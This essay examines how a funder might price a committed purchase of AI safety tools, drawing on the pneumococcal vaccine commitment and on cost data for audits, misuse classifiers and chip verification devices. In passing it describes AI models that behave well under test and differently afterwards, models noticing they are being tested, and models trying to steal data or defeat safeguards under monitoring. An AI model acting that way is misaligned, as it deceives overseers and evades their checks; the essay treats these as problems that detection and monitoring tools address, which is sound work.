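# Pricing structures for committed purchases of AI safety tools

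## What a committed purchase is and which risks it divides

A committed purchase is a buyer's binding promise, made before a product exists, to pay stated sums if a supplier delivers the product and it meets stated conditions. Buyers make such promises where ordinary demand gives companies too little reason to invest. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made one to bring vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, to low-income countries. Frontier, a buyer set up in 2022 by the payments company Stripe and several partners, does something similar for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, also needs tools that nobody sells yet. The hard part of using committed purchases for these tools is setting the price, because the buyer has to do so before anyone knows what the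 tool will cost to make.

In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Suppose a foundation wants auditors like these to do useful work. Auditors can question an AI model and read its answers, but a model may behave well under test and differently afterwards. The foundation would like auditors to have software that examines a model's internal computations and predicts, with a known error rate, whether the model will behave differently after testing. Suppose also that nobody sells such software and nobody is sure how to build it. The foundation has money but no engineers, so it has to decide what to offer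 and to whom.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

Foundations usually fund work through grants. The foundation picks a promising team and pays for its salaries and computing without knowing whether it will succeed. Economists call this push funding. With pull funding, the foundation describes the result it wants and pays whoever achieves it. Ruth Levine, who helped turn this idea into a working proposal for vaccines, explains in *Advance Market Commitments* that funders don't have to guess which company will succeed, and they pay nothing if nobody develops the product.

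*AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the conditions that favour pull funding: nobody can predict the winner, applicants know things about their own chances that they cannot credibly convey, and a valid solution is easy to verify. The audit tool probably meets all but the last. To check it, someone would have to build models with planted faults and count how many the tool finds, and a tool that finds those may still miss faults that arise by accident. Drug regulators can check a vaccine, but outside health, Levine notes, the funders would have to create a judge that both sides accept.

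Nobody has to choose one kind of funding for everything. The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, a paper with the same title as Levine's essay, present pull money as a supplement to direct research support. (All three helped to design the vaccine scheme, so they are not neutral about it.)

A buyer who chooses a committed purchase still has to decide how to structure the payments over time. In an advance market commitment, the funder sets the money aside beforehand, and any supplier whose product qualifies can take up the offer. If the audit tool were bought under the structure the vaccine donors chose, auditors would pay a modest base price per audit, and the foundation would add a subsidy, the top-up, to each one until its fund ran out. In return, the supplier would have to keep selling afterwards at or below a lower cap, the tail price.

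The foundation could instead sign an offtake agreement, a contract with one supplier to buy stated future quantities at stated prices and to pay on delivery. The price per unit falls over the contract, so the first audits cost much more than the last. The high early price helps the developer recover its upfront spending, and the lower later price commits it to making the tool cheaper to run. Frontier buys carbon removal on similar terms.

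The foundation could instead make milestone payments, as governments do in staged contracts. It would pay a fixed sum each time the developer passed a defined stage, whether or not the final product worked. For example, it might make one payment for a prototype that finds planted faults in a small model, and a larger one when the tool does the same on the most capable AI models. Milestone payments fall between push and pull, since the foundation pays for results along the way but may end up with no tool.

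### Hold-up

Why sign anything in advance? The foundation could tell developers that it is keen, wait until somebody builds the tool, and buy it then.

In this invented example, the development cost, which the developer spends once before any sale, is $20 million. The running cost of supplying each audit, mostly computing, is $10,000. The foundation expects to pay for 200 audits over the tool's life and values each at $250,000. Together the audits are worth $50 million and cost $22 million, so the tool is well worth building. Both sides gain at any price between $110,000 and $250,000 per audit.

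Suppose the foundation has expressed interest but signed nothing. The developer spends its $20 million and the tool works. When the two sides negotiate a price, the developer can't recover the $20 million, so it is better off selling at any price above $10,000 than not selling. The foundation therefore offers $15,000. The developer accepts, earns $1 million over its running costs, and loses $19 million on the project. A developer who expects this won't build the tool, and the foundation goes without it even though it would have paid $130,000.

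This is hold-up, a buyer's power to force the price down once the developer has sunk its investment. Even a charity with a fixed budget and other causes to pay for will find $15,000 hard to resist.

How much damage hold-up does depends on how the two sides bargain. Once the tool exists, there is $48 million to divide, because each of the 200 audits is worth $240,000 more than it costs to run. A developer who expects to keep at least 42 per cent of that will go ahead, so an even split would be enough. If the tool has only a 50 per cent chance of working, however, the developer has to make $40 million over running costs when it succeeds to make up for the times when it fails. That is 83 per cent of the $48 million, and few sellers could count on getting that much from a lone buyer. The developer's reservation price for an advance commitment (the lowest payment at which it will take part) has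 risen from $110,000 per audit to $210,000. The foundation should still be willing to pay that, but only a promise made beforehand will persuade the developer that it will.

Kremer and his co-authors describe a formal model with the same sequence, in which firms invest first and bargain afterwards. In the model, a firm may never develop the vaccine, or may develop it but build too little capacity to supply poor countries. They add that political pressure for a lower price grows once a vaccine exists.

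The argument is weaker where a developer has other potential customers, most obviously the companies that build the most capable AI models. Still, those companies have limited reason to pay well for software meant to find fault with their own products. Reputation also offers some protection, because a foundation that squeezes one developer will struggle to attract the next, though this matters less to a foundation that only wants to buy one tool.

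### Five risks

A binding price deals with hold-up. Other things can still go wrong, and the contract settles who pays for them.

Technical risk is the chance that the tool never works. The funder bears it under a grant, but the developer bears it under payment on delivery and charges more to cover it, which is why the reservation price nearly doubled above.

Cost risk is the chance that building or running the tool costs more or less than expected. Under a fixed price, the developer bears this risk. It covers any overrun, and if the tool costs less than expected, it keeps the difference and the buyer has overpaid. Levine calls price setting potentially the most problematic part of an advance market commitment because it requires educated guesses about production costs. If the tail price is set below the running cost, the supplier loses money on every sale it has promised to make.

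Volume risk is the chance that the buyer takes fewer units than the developer hoped. At $130,000 per audit, the developer makes a profit of $4 million on 200 audits. With only 100, it loses $8 million, even if the tool works and everyone keeps their promises. The vaccine scheme reduced this risk by guaranteeing a minimum purchase in the early years. A top-up fund that stays open until it is empty also helps, because slow sales then delay payments from the fund but don't cancel them.

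Delay is dangerous in AI, however, because of replacement risk, the chance that a working tool becomes obsolete or stops being useful before the contract has paid for it. The vaccine suppliers signed up for ten years, but an audit tool that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, or a rival may do the job better. A developer could deliver exactly what the contract required and still see half the fund go unspent because buyers no longer have a reason to use the tool.

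Another risk is buyer default, where the buyer cannot or will not pay. Levine writes that foundations can make legally binding commitments, but many governments, including that of the United States, cannot easily do so without special legislation. In AI safety, donors may also lose the wealth they planned to pay from. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated 10 per cent, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the largest safety donors are heavily exposed to such a fall. These are a few people's guesses, but they suggest that buyers should set cash aside where they cannot withdraw it. That cash is worth much more to a developer than a promise to pay in 2030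 out of AI shares.

### Close and distant targets

How much each of these risks matters depends on how far the product is from market. Kremer and his co-authors distinguish technologically close targets from distant ones, partly by what each side knows. When the target is distant, the researchers know much more than the funder about whether their approach could work. As the product nears the market, the funder can see from published clinical trials that it works, but can only guess what it will cost to make, while the firm has already settled on a production method. The buyer knows more than the developer about its own budget and how many units it will really take.

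AI safety tools may not follow this pattern neatly. Software has no standard equivalent of a published trial, so even when a tool is nearly finished, a funder might not know whether it works or what it costs.

How far off a product is also affects how much a buyer can trust its own specification. A specification written years ahead can easily describe a product that passes every test but that nobody wants. For distant targets, Kremer and his co-authors therefore value a payment from users, which shows whether they want the product. The base price that auditors would pay for the audit tool could serve this purpose. For a close target, the buyer can more or less see what it is getting, and the danger is that companies with a product almost ready will lobby for specifications that include their approach and exclude their rivals'.

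At the time of the purchase commitment, a pneumococcal vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and versions for the strains in developing countries were in late-stage trials. The vaccine's success is good evidence that a committed purchase can get a nearly finished product made in quantity, but much weaker evidence that it can get something like the audit tool developed, which may need a research breakthrough first.

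### How funders pay for AI safety work in 2026

Most philanthropic and public money for AI safety arrives as grants. The biggest recent one went to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation whose chief executive called it the organisation's biggest technical AI safety grant so far, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Neither part depends on results. One advantage of grants is speed, and this one was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

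That award is more than three times the size of two better-known programmes combined. One is a fund of just over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, described in *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body unconnected to the carbon removal buyer. The fund's most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025. The other is the UK-led Alignment Project, which had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That announcement, in February 2026, also promised a new round for the summer. The institute later said on the programme's page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. The promise was not binding, so any researcher who had planned around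 the summer round bore the risk that it would not happen.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has since listed. Only part of any such money would go to AI safety, but the prospect has led people to look for ways to spend it.

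*Pulling on AI safety with money*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the user bpomo in May 2026, proposes that the OpenAI Foundation commit billions of dollars to specified safety outcomes. A public contest would first gather ideas. Experts would then put a value on each outcome (the post's example is $1.2 billion for automatically tracing how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour), and lawyers and economists would work out whether a contract could cover it. Investors would back the teams with the best chance of winning.

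A commenter objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that where a good measure does exist, AI systems may already be able to work on the problem by themselves. The author replied that some goals are easy to state even though nobody knows how to reach them, and suggested formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a given property, as the most likely example. That seems right, but it leaves out a lot of what safety researchers care about. The author also concedes that competitors will pursue exactly what the funder specifies and might leave once they are paid. A poorly written specification can hurt competitors too. According to the post, several teams in one contest run by the prize organisation XPRIZE met the objective criteria but failed the subjective judging, and no grand prize was awarded.

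The post mostly discusses prizes. A prize is a single payment for reaching a goal, and a supplier who has won one doesn't have to sell the tool to anyone. Auditors who want to use the tool month after month need someone to keep it running at a price they can afford, and a committed purchase can require this.

No funder appears to have made a committed purchase of an AI safety tool as of early December 2026. The White House pledges commit six companies to hiring auditors, but auditing is a service that is already on sale. The closest example in AI is the UK government's June 2026 plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, which set aside £150 million as an advance commitment to buy novel AI chips, some of them from start-ups, for a national supercomputer. The conditions for buying a chip are far easier to write down than those for the audit tool, because a chip's speed and power use are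 easy to measure.

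## What an AI safety tool costs to build and to run

To promise a price for the audit tool, the foundation needs at least a rough idea of what such tools cost, and the costs of software and hardware differ a lot. A software tool, such as an automated audit or a classifier that screens an AI model's conversations for misuse, takes a lot of skilled work to create. After that, the supplier pays for the computing each use needs, and can rent ten times as much if it gets ten times as many customers. A hardware tool, such as a device that attaches to an AI chip and verifies how the owner uses the chip, also has a development cost, but someone then has to manufacture every unit, and has to pay for the production line before knowing how many units will sell.

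### What an audit costs to run

In most automated audits, one AI model, the auditor, tries to provoke the model under test into behaving badly, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. Providers charge for all three models by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that an average run of Petri, a free audit tool from Anthropic, used 717,000 tokens, about two-thirds of them by the auditor. SimpleAudit, another free tool, used 422,000.

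At the list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 given in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the auditor's share of a Petri run costs roughly $1.20, partly because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for text the model has already processed. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a similar figure, about $1 per audit, for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that checked customised models for signs that someone had trained them to be harmful. Training each customised model had cost $120 on average.

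An audit can cost thousands of dollars because it takes many runs to detect rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At $2 a run, which includes some allowance for the judge and the model under test, that costs $6,000. If the model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, the cost rises to $60,000. The error rate that the buyer writes into the specification can affect the running cost more than anything the developer does.

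Costs also multiply in tests of what models can do, as opposed to how they behave. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine tests, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run. Running everything eight times, to make the results statistically credible, would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). In hacking tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a single attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so finding out what a model can do on hard tasks gets steadily more expensive.

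Development costs are harder to find because companies rarely publish them, but research papers can give some idea of the scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse classifier built at Anthropic. The paper has 29 authors, and testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the classifier's final version.

AI safety tools need further spending after launch. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and by January 2026 it had to add 70 new scenarios and new measures to counter models noticing that they were being tested (Anthropic, *Petri 2.0*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has to build longer tasks as models improve, because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). If a contract treats development as a one-off expense, the supplier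 will have no money for this upkeep, and an audit tool would probably stop being useful within a year or so without it.

### From 24 per cent to 1 per cent in a year

Anthropic's misuse classifiers provide the best public record of how quickly a safety tool's running cost can change. They read conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, such as requests for help with biological weapons. In early 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to serve the model. The researchers estimated this kind of overhead by counting the tokens each classifier would process in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai. In January 2026, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the overhead of a new version at about 1 per cent.

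The fall is real, with one catch. The 1 per cent is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper one. Cunningham and colleagues get around this by comparing the designs with each other:

| Design | Computing used (first version = 100) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | Separate classifiers read the user's message and the model's reply |
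| Exchange classifier | 150 | One classifier reads the reply together with the message |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | A small classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of traffic to a larger one |
| Production version | 3.5 | A probe reads the model's internal computations and passes on about 5.5 per cent |

Taking 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 gives 0.8, which fits Anthropic's claim. The cheapest version was also the hardest to break, so the company didn't weaken protection to get the saving.

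The last row matters most to an outside supplier. A probe is a tiny calculation on numbers the model already produces. In the paper's example, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate model. But a supplier can use a probe only if the AI company lets it see inside the model. Without that access, the supplier could get only as far as the cascade.

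Suppose a buyer had signed a three-year contract in January 2025 to pay an outside supplier 30 cents for screening each dollar's worth of model computing. The supplier's margin would start at about 6 cents. A year later, it would be 29 cents if the supplier could match Anthropic's design. A buyer who expected costs to fall might have offered 5 cents from the second year. That would easily cover the costs of a supplier with a probe, but a supplier limited to the cascade would still spend 6.6 cents and lose money.

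The fall in running costs was partly predictable. Anthropic researchers had already reported in 2025 that a separate filter model added about 25 per cent to running costs, and that reusing the protected model's own computations might cut this a lot. A well-read buyer could therefore have known that a large drop was possible, but not when it would come or whether an outside supplier would share in it. Setting a schedule of falling prices, like the one Frontier uses for carbon removal, requires knowing both.

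The work a monitoring tool has to do can also grow. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that the company's monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitored. The system starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity and need little computing. It sends suspicious cases to AI investigators that use progressively more computing and examine the whole sequence of the model's actions for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. In September OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of tools by outside customers of its GPT-6 Astra model, "with significant compute cost". I think the 1 per cent and 20 per cent figures measure different work, since Anthropic's classifier looks for a few kinds of dangerous conversation and OpenAI's system looks for a model misbehaving on its own.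 But a supplier that had promised to "monitor the model" at a price based on the first figure would be in serious trouble if the buyer came to expect the kind of monitoring behind the second.

### Devices for AI chips

There are fewer published figures for hardware, because nobody sells the product yet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is the most developed proposal. It describes a processor that monitors an AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules. The processor sits inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. A company could use it to prove to a regulator or a foreign government how much computing went into training a model, without handing over the model.

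An essay from IFP, an American think tank, estimates that reaching a mature prototype would cost around $30 million over three years, after which industry would take over. The essay's author also worked on the proposal, so this is an advocate's estimate. Donors have offered much less. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which covered workshops and security testing as well as prototypes.

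Petrie and Aarne also guess at how much extra cost AI companies would accept: 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong support from the top. These figures are limits on what buyers would pay, not estimates of what a device costs to make, and there is no settled design on which to base such an estimate.

The limits still show how much sales volume matters. If an AI chip costs $40,000 and its buyer will pay 2 per cent more for a safety device, the device can sell for up to $800. Even if the device cost nothing to make, the developer would need to sell 37,500 of them to recover $30 million. If the buyer would pay 20 per cent more, the developer would need to sell 3,750.

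Timing depends on where the device goes. Building it into the chip itself gives the best security but requires the chip manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding a separately manufactured device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily. Changing the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, would be faster still and, much like software, would cost almost nothing per unit, but it would rely on the chip's existing security.

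### Why forecasts miss in both directions

Most of the cost of developing software is people's time, and AI systems now do much of the programming and some of the work that follows. Researchers who built audits by hand had to construct test environments, run the models, read the transcripts and combine the results. Anthropic says Petri automates much of this. A 2024 estimate that a tool would need twenty engineers for two years could easily have been several times too high.

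Running costs can also drop suddenly. In a chart that the programmer Simon Willison discussed, the freely downloadable model DeepSeek V4 Flash completed tasks for about 3 cents each, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times more. Purpose-built chips might cut costs further. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate that their design would generate a small model's output with less than 1/300 of the energy a leading Nvidia chip needs, and would return a misuse classifier's verdict almost 40 times faster. They haven't manufactured the chip yet, and they concede that better software for the Nvidia chip would roughly halve these advantages.

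An audit tool may not benefit much from cheap models, however. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the guide for Petri users, recommends a strong model as auditor and the strongest available as judge, and warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. The model under test is usually the newest one, and the cost of testing new models has been rising. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that one full run of a standard suite cost $4,970 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 on its successor, Claude Fable 5.

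The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of completing a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates the cost per task by dividing the total bill for running its evaluation suite by the number of tasks. On 1 September it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20 per cent more than Fable 5. Anthropic had cut one of its prices by three-quarters, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40 per cent of the cost, although Artificial Analysis noted that its token prices were 2.5 times those of OpenAI's previous model.

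Chips and memory are scarce because data centres are buying so much of both. This raises the price of computing for software tools, but it affects hardware tools more, because the maker of a verification device needs some of the same components and factory time as AI chip companies and is a much smaller customer.

### What to count as one unit

The contract also has to say what the buyer is buying, and this choice moves volume risk between the two sides.

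Paying per audit run suits software because the payment rises with the computing used. But a run has no standard size. Petri's users can change the maximum number of turns in a conversation (30 by default) and repeat a scenario as often as they like, so a supplier paid per run has a reason to make its runs short and numerous. The supplier also bears most of the volume risk, because customers can save money by running fewer audits. Customers might also share results. Hugging Face complains that AI companies, academics, audit organisations and journalists all pay separately for overlapping tests, and urges them to publish results in a common format. That would benefit everyone except suppliers that had expected to sell the same test to several customers.

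Paying per model version gives the supplier the clearer job of reaching a verdict on each model, using as many runs as it takes. Sales then depend on how often AI companies release models, which neither side controls. The supplier may also be unable to keep up with releases. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that limited capacity means it may skip some entirely. Versions also differ in cost. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, so a flat fee per version would need to specify the setting.

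Some people in the field would rather audit the organisations that build AI than individual models. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the case for this in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a similar line and would also cover models that a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. If auditors work this way, demand for the tool depends on the number of companies under audit rather than the number of models. With six companies, losing one would cut sales by a sixth.

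An annual licence suits that kind of customer better. The developer gets the same income whether the auditor uses the tool twice or two hundred times, so the buyer bears the risk of low use until renewal, when it passes to the developer. Heavy use raises the developer's costs unless customers pay for their own computing, as Petri's users do. I think an annual licence on those terms is the most sensible arrangement for software whose running cost is hard to predict, because the fee then only has to cover development and upkeep.

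The obvious pricing unit for hardware is the device. Demand could be close to zero for years and then jump if a government or treaty required the devices. A customer who has fitted one to every chip has no reason to buy more until it replaces the chips. Because the manufacturer has to build capacity first, it would probably want a guaranteed minimum order, which puts much of the volume risk on the buyer.

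### Tools that companies build or give away

A software developer often has little hope of recovering remaining costs from other customers after the committed purchase ends, because the richest potential customers can make their own tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both built their monitoring systems in-house. They also had access to their own models' internal computations, which outside suppliers lack by default.

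Other developers give their tools away. Anthropic has used Petri in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has donated it so that others can use and develop it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a misuse classifier, is free to download. It returns a safe or unsafe verdict and the category of rule most at stake, which is much of what a paying customer would want.

Free tools still cost money to use because someone has to pay for the computing and interpret the results. But they make it hard for developers of competing tools to charge much more than the running cost. Such a developer will want the committed purchase to cover nearly all of its development cost and will treat later sales as a bonus. It will also worry about replacement risk, since an AI company might release a free equivalent partway through the contract.

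An outside auditor may need a tool that the audited company didn't build, or at least one whose workings the auditor can inspect, and in-house monitors don't meet that need. Free tools can help a tool developer as well as compete with it, because building on a free tool such as Petri is cheaper than starting from nothing.

In-house competition looks like less of a threat to verification hardware. IFP argues that no company in the industry has the combination of skills, resources and incentives to build it alone. But the chip manufacturers control the best place to put it, and if one of them built verification into its next generation of chips, the market for add-on devices would shrink to the chips already in use.

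## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment's top-up and tail price

A vaccine maker, like the maker of a verification device for AI chips, has to pay for a factory before it knows how many units will sell. In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to solve that problem for pneumococcal vaccines. The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, foundations and vaccine companies that pays for vaccines in low-income countries. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, signed the contracts and placed the orders.

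Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), any manufacturer could apply, and an independent committee decided whether its vaccine met a published specification. If it did, the manufacturer could promise to supply UNICEF with at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years in return for a share of the $1.5 billion. Gavi expected the eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a supplier that promised a tenth of that could collect a tenth of the fund.

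UNICEF paid $7 for each early dose. Gavi and the country receiving the vaccine covered the base price, which could not exceed $3.50 at the start, and a top-up from the donors' fund covered the rest. Once a supplier had used up its share of the fund, it received only the base price, called the tail price.

### One contract in numbers

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in March 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year for up to ten years at a tail price of $3.50, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. That was 15 per cent of the annual target of 200 million doses, so each company could collect the same share of the top-up fund, or $225 million. At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, that money covers about 64 million of the 300 million doses.

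| Part of the contract | Doses | Price per dose | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| With top-up | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Tail | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

If UNICEF bought the full amount every year, the supplier would collect all its top-ups in a little over two years and then sell at $3.50 for nearly eight years.

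The fund was $1.5 billion and the target was 2 billion doses over ten years, so a supplier's top-ups were worth 75 cents for every dose it promised. The $7 early price affected only how soon the supplier received that money. A lower tail price made each top-up larger but did not change the total. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a tail price of $2, a promise of 100 million doses, and a $75 million share of the fund. At an early price of $7, it would receive a $5 top-up on each of its first 15 million doses and an average of $2.75 per dose over all 100 million.

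UNICEF committed to buy far less than the suppliers committed to provide. It had to order at least 20 per cent of one year's supply in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. For a contract of 30 million doses a year, these minimums total 13.5 million doses, or 4.5 per cent of the 300 million that the supplier had to keep available. From the fourth year, UNICEF could order as much or as little as it liked.

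### Who bore which risk

GSK and Pfizer bore the technical risk, which was small for vaccines already in late-stage trials. A supplier could sell early doses at $7 while still building capacity, but if the capacity wasn't ready by the deadline, the contract ended and the supplier had to repay the top-ups.

The agreed price dealt with most of the hold-up problem. The terms also kept the buyers from making the test harder, since the committee could only relax the specification, and only if no manufacturer could meet the original. Copying this rule for the audit tool would be awkward, because a specification that nobody can tighten would soon be out of date as new models are released.

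The suppliers were not fully protected, however. Gavi and the World Bank, which managed the donors' money, could jointly suspend payments if they judged that the scheme was irreversibly falling short of its goals. UNICEF could withdraw without penalty on 90 days' notice if its governing body decided that taking part was no longer appropriate.

The suppliers bore almost all the volume risk. In *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, Snyder, Begor and Berndt simulated the scheme, which Snyder and Berndt had helped design, with a single profit-seeking supplier. When demand was equally likely to be 200 million doses a year or none, the supplier promised nothing. When the real contract's small minimum orders were added, it promised the full 200 million.

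They argue that whoever has the most control over an uncertainty should insure the others against it. Gavi and the donors could help countries introduce the vaccine, whereas the manufacturer of a proven vaccine could do little about demand. For the audit tool, the AI companies have the most control because they decide how much access auditors get, but they would not be party to the foundation's contract.

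Vaccine suppliers faced a modest risk that a better product would replace theirs, and paying the top-up early reduced that risk further. A better vaccine that arrived in year five might take a supplier's orders, but by then the supplier would probably have collected its $225 million top-up. A developer whose audit tool lasted only eighteen months might not collect its full top-up.

The top-up fund was fairly secure against buyer default, because the World Bank committed to pay out up to $1.5 billion from the donors' grants. But nobody had set aside money for the base price. Snyder and colleagues calculate that Gavi would have to spend $6.3 billion if countries took 200 million doses a year for ten years, four times the donors' pledge. After the third year, UNICEF's orders depended on Gavi having the cash. This problem is much smaller for software. In the earlier example, 200 audits would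 cost $2 million to run, a tenth of what the tool cost to develop.

### Serving the tail

A country that adds a vaccine to its childhood schedule can't easily drop it. Without a price cap, a supplier could collect the top-ups and then charge whatever the countries would pay. The donors therefore paid top-ups only to suppliers that agreed to cap the tail price.

Suppliers faced penalties if they stopped delivering. Suppose a supplier promises 300 million doses, delivers 100 million, collects its full $225 million in top-ups and then refuses further orders. It has to return two-thirds of the top-ups, or $150 million, because it failed to deliver two-thirds of the doses. For three years under the model contract, it also has to pay any extra cost to UNICEF of buying the missing doses elsewhere. If UNICEF can't find enough doses, the supplier has to return the other $75 million as well.

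In case a dose came to cost more than $3.50 to make, a manufacturer could ask the committee every three years to raise the cap, or sooner if general prices had risen by 7 per cent. To get an increase above inflation, it had to show its costs. The committee would then decide how to divide the increase between the countries, Gavi and the manufacturers.

If the committee refused, the supplier would have to choose between delivering at a loss and paying the penalties. Returning the top-ups costs 75 cents for each undelivered dose, so with a tail price of $3.50, the supplier would do better to keep delivering unless its running cost was above $4.25 a dose. The charge for replacement doses raises that threshold.

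A manufacturer that hasn't signed faces no penalties and will refuse much more readily. In another of Snyder and colleagues' simulations, the running cost is between $3 and $4, and only the manufacturer knows the figure. If the cost is $3.80 or more, the manufacturer turns the contract down and supplies nothing. Raising the tail price to $3.75 is enough to make it promise all 200 million doses at any cost between $3 and $4.

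In practice the tail prices only went down. A tail price for the audit tool would be harder to keep because the tool has to work on each new model, whereas a vaccine dose made in 2020 is much the same product as one made in 2012. General inflation would be a poor guide to the tool's costs, which can double from one model to the next. A tail price would be safer if auditors paid for their own computing, as they do under the annual licence.

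The penalties also work only if the supplier can pay them. GSK could return $225 million, but a start-up that had spent its top-ups on salaries could not. A foundation dealing with small developers might do better to hold back part of each top-up and release it as the developer supplies the tool at the tail price.

### Why a plain subsidy buys too little capacity

The donors' original plan would have let a single manufacturer collect the whole $1.5 billion no matter how few doses it promised. A group of economists that included Kremer, Levin and Snyder recommended limiting each supplier's share of the money to its share of the 200 million doses. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) later used a formal model to show why this limit matters.

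The model describes a hold-up problem between a donor and one supplier. By the time they bargain, the supplier has already paid the whole cost of its capacity, but it keeps only a fraction β of the gains from trade. Without a commitment, it therefore invests as if each unit of capacity cost κ/β, where κ is the true cost. If it expects to keep half the gains, it acts as though the factory cost twice as much and builds a factory that is too small.

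If a donor adds a fund of size F that pays a fixed top-up on each dose until the money runs out, and the fund earns interest in the meantime, the supplier's expected profit rises by βF. That gain doesn't depend on the size of the factory, so the supplier builds the same factory as before and the donor gets no extra capacity for its money.

Suppose a single supplier receives the full $1.5 billion, paid out at $3.50 a dose. Suppose also, as Snyder and colleagues do, that a dose costs $3.50 to make, so the supplier makes no profit on doses sold at the tail price, and that each dose of annual capacity costs $4 to install.

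- A factory for 200 million doses a year costs $800 million and collects the whole fund in about two years.
- A factory for 50 million doses a year costs $200 million and collects the same fund in under nine years.

The supplier saves $600 million by building the small plant. Waiting costs the supplier nothing if the fund earns interest, and only about $200 million, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, if it doesn't.

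Under the economists' rule, the small factory can collect only a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Building the large one brings in another $1,125 million and costs an extra $600 million, so a profit-seeking supplier will build it. In the model, the supplier's gain from the fund becomes βF multiplied by the share of the target that it promises, so each extra dose promised increases the gain. In Snyder and colleagues' simulation, the lone supplier provides 200 million doses a year with the rule and 55 million without it.

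The simulation and the later model disagree about how far competition would solve the problem without the rule. In the simulation, two suppliers competing for the fund provide 187 million doses a year, and three provide the full 200 million. In the later model, a plain subsidy adds no capacity however many suppliers there are, because the model's assumptions about bargaining between suppliers and the donor keep each supplier's expected share of the fund the same whatever it builds. Real companies probably behave somewhere between the two. With only two vaccines close to approval, the donors had good reason not to rely on competition.

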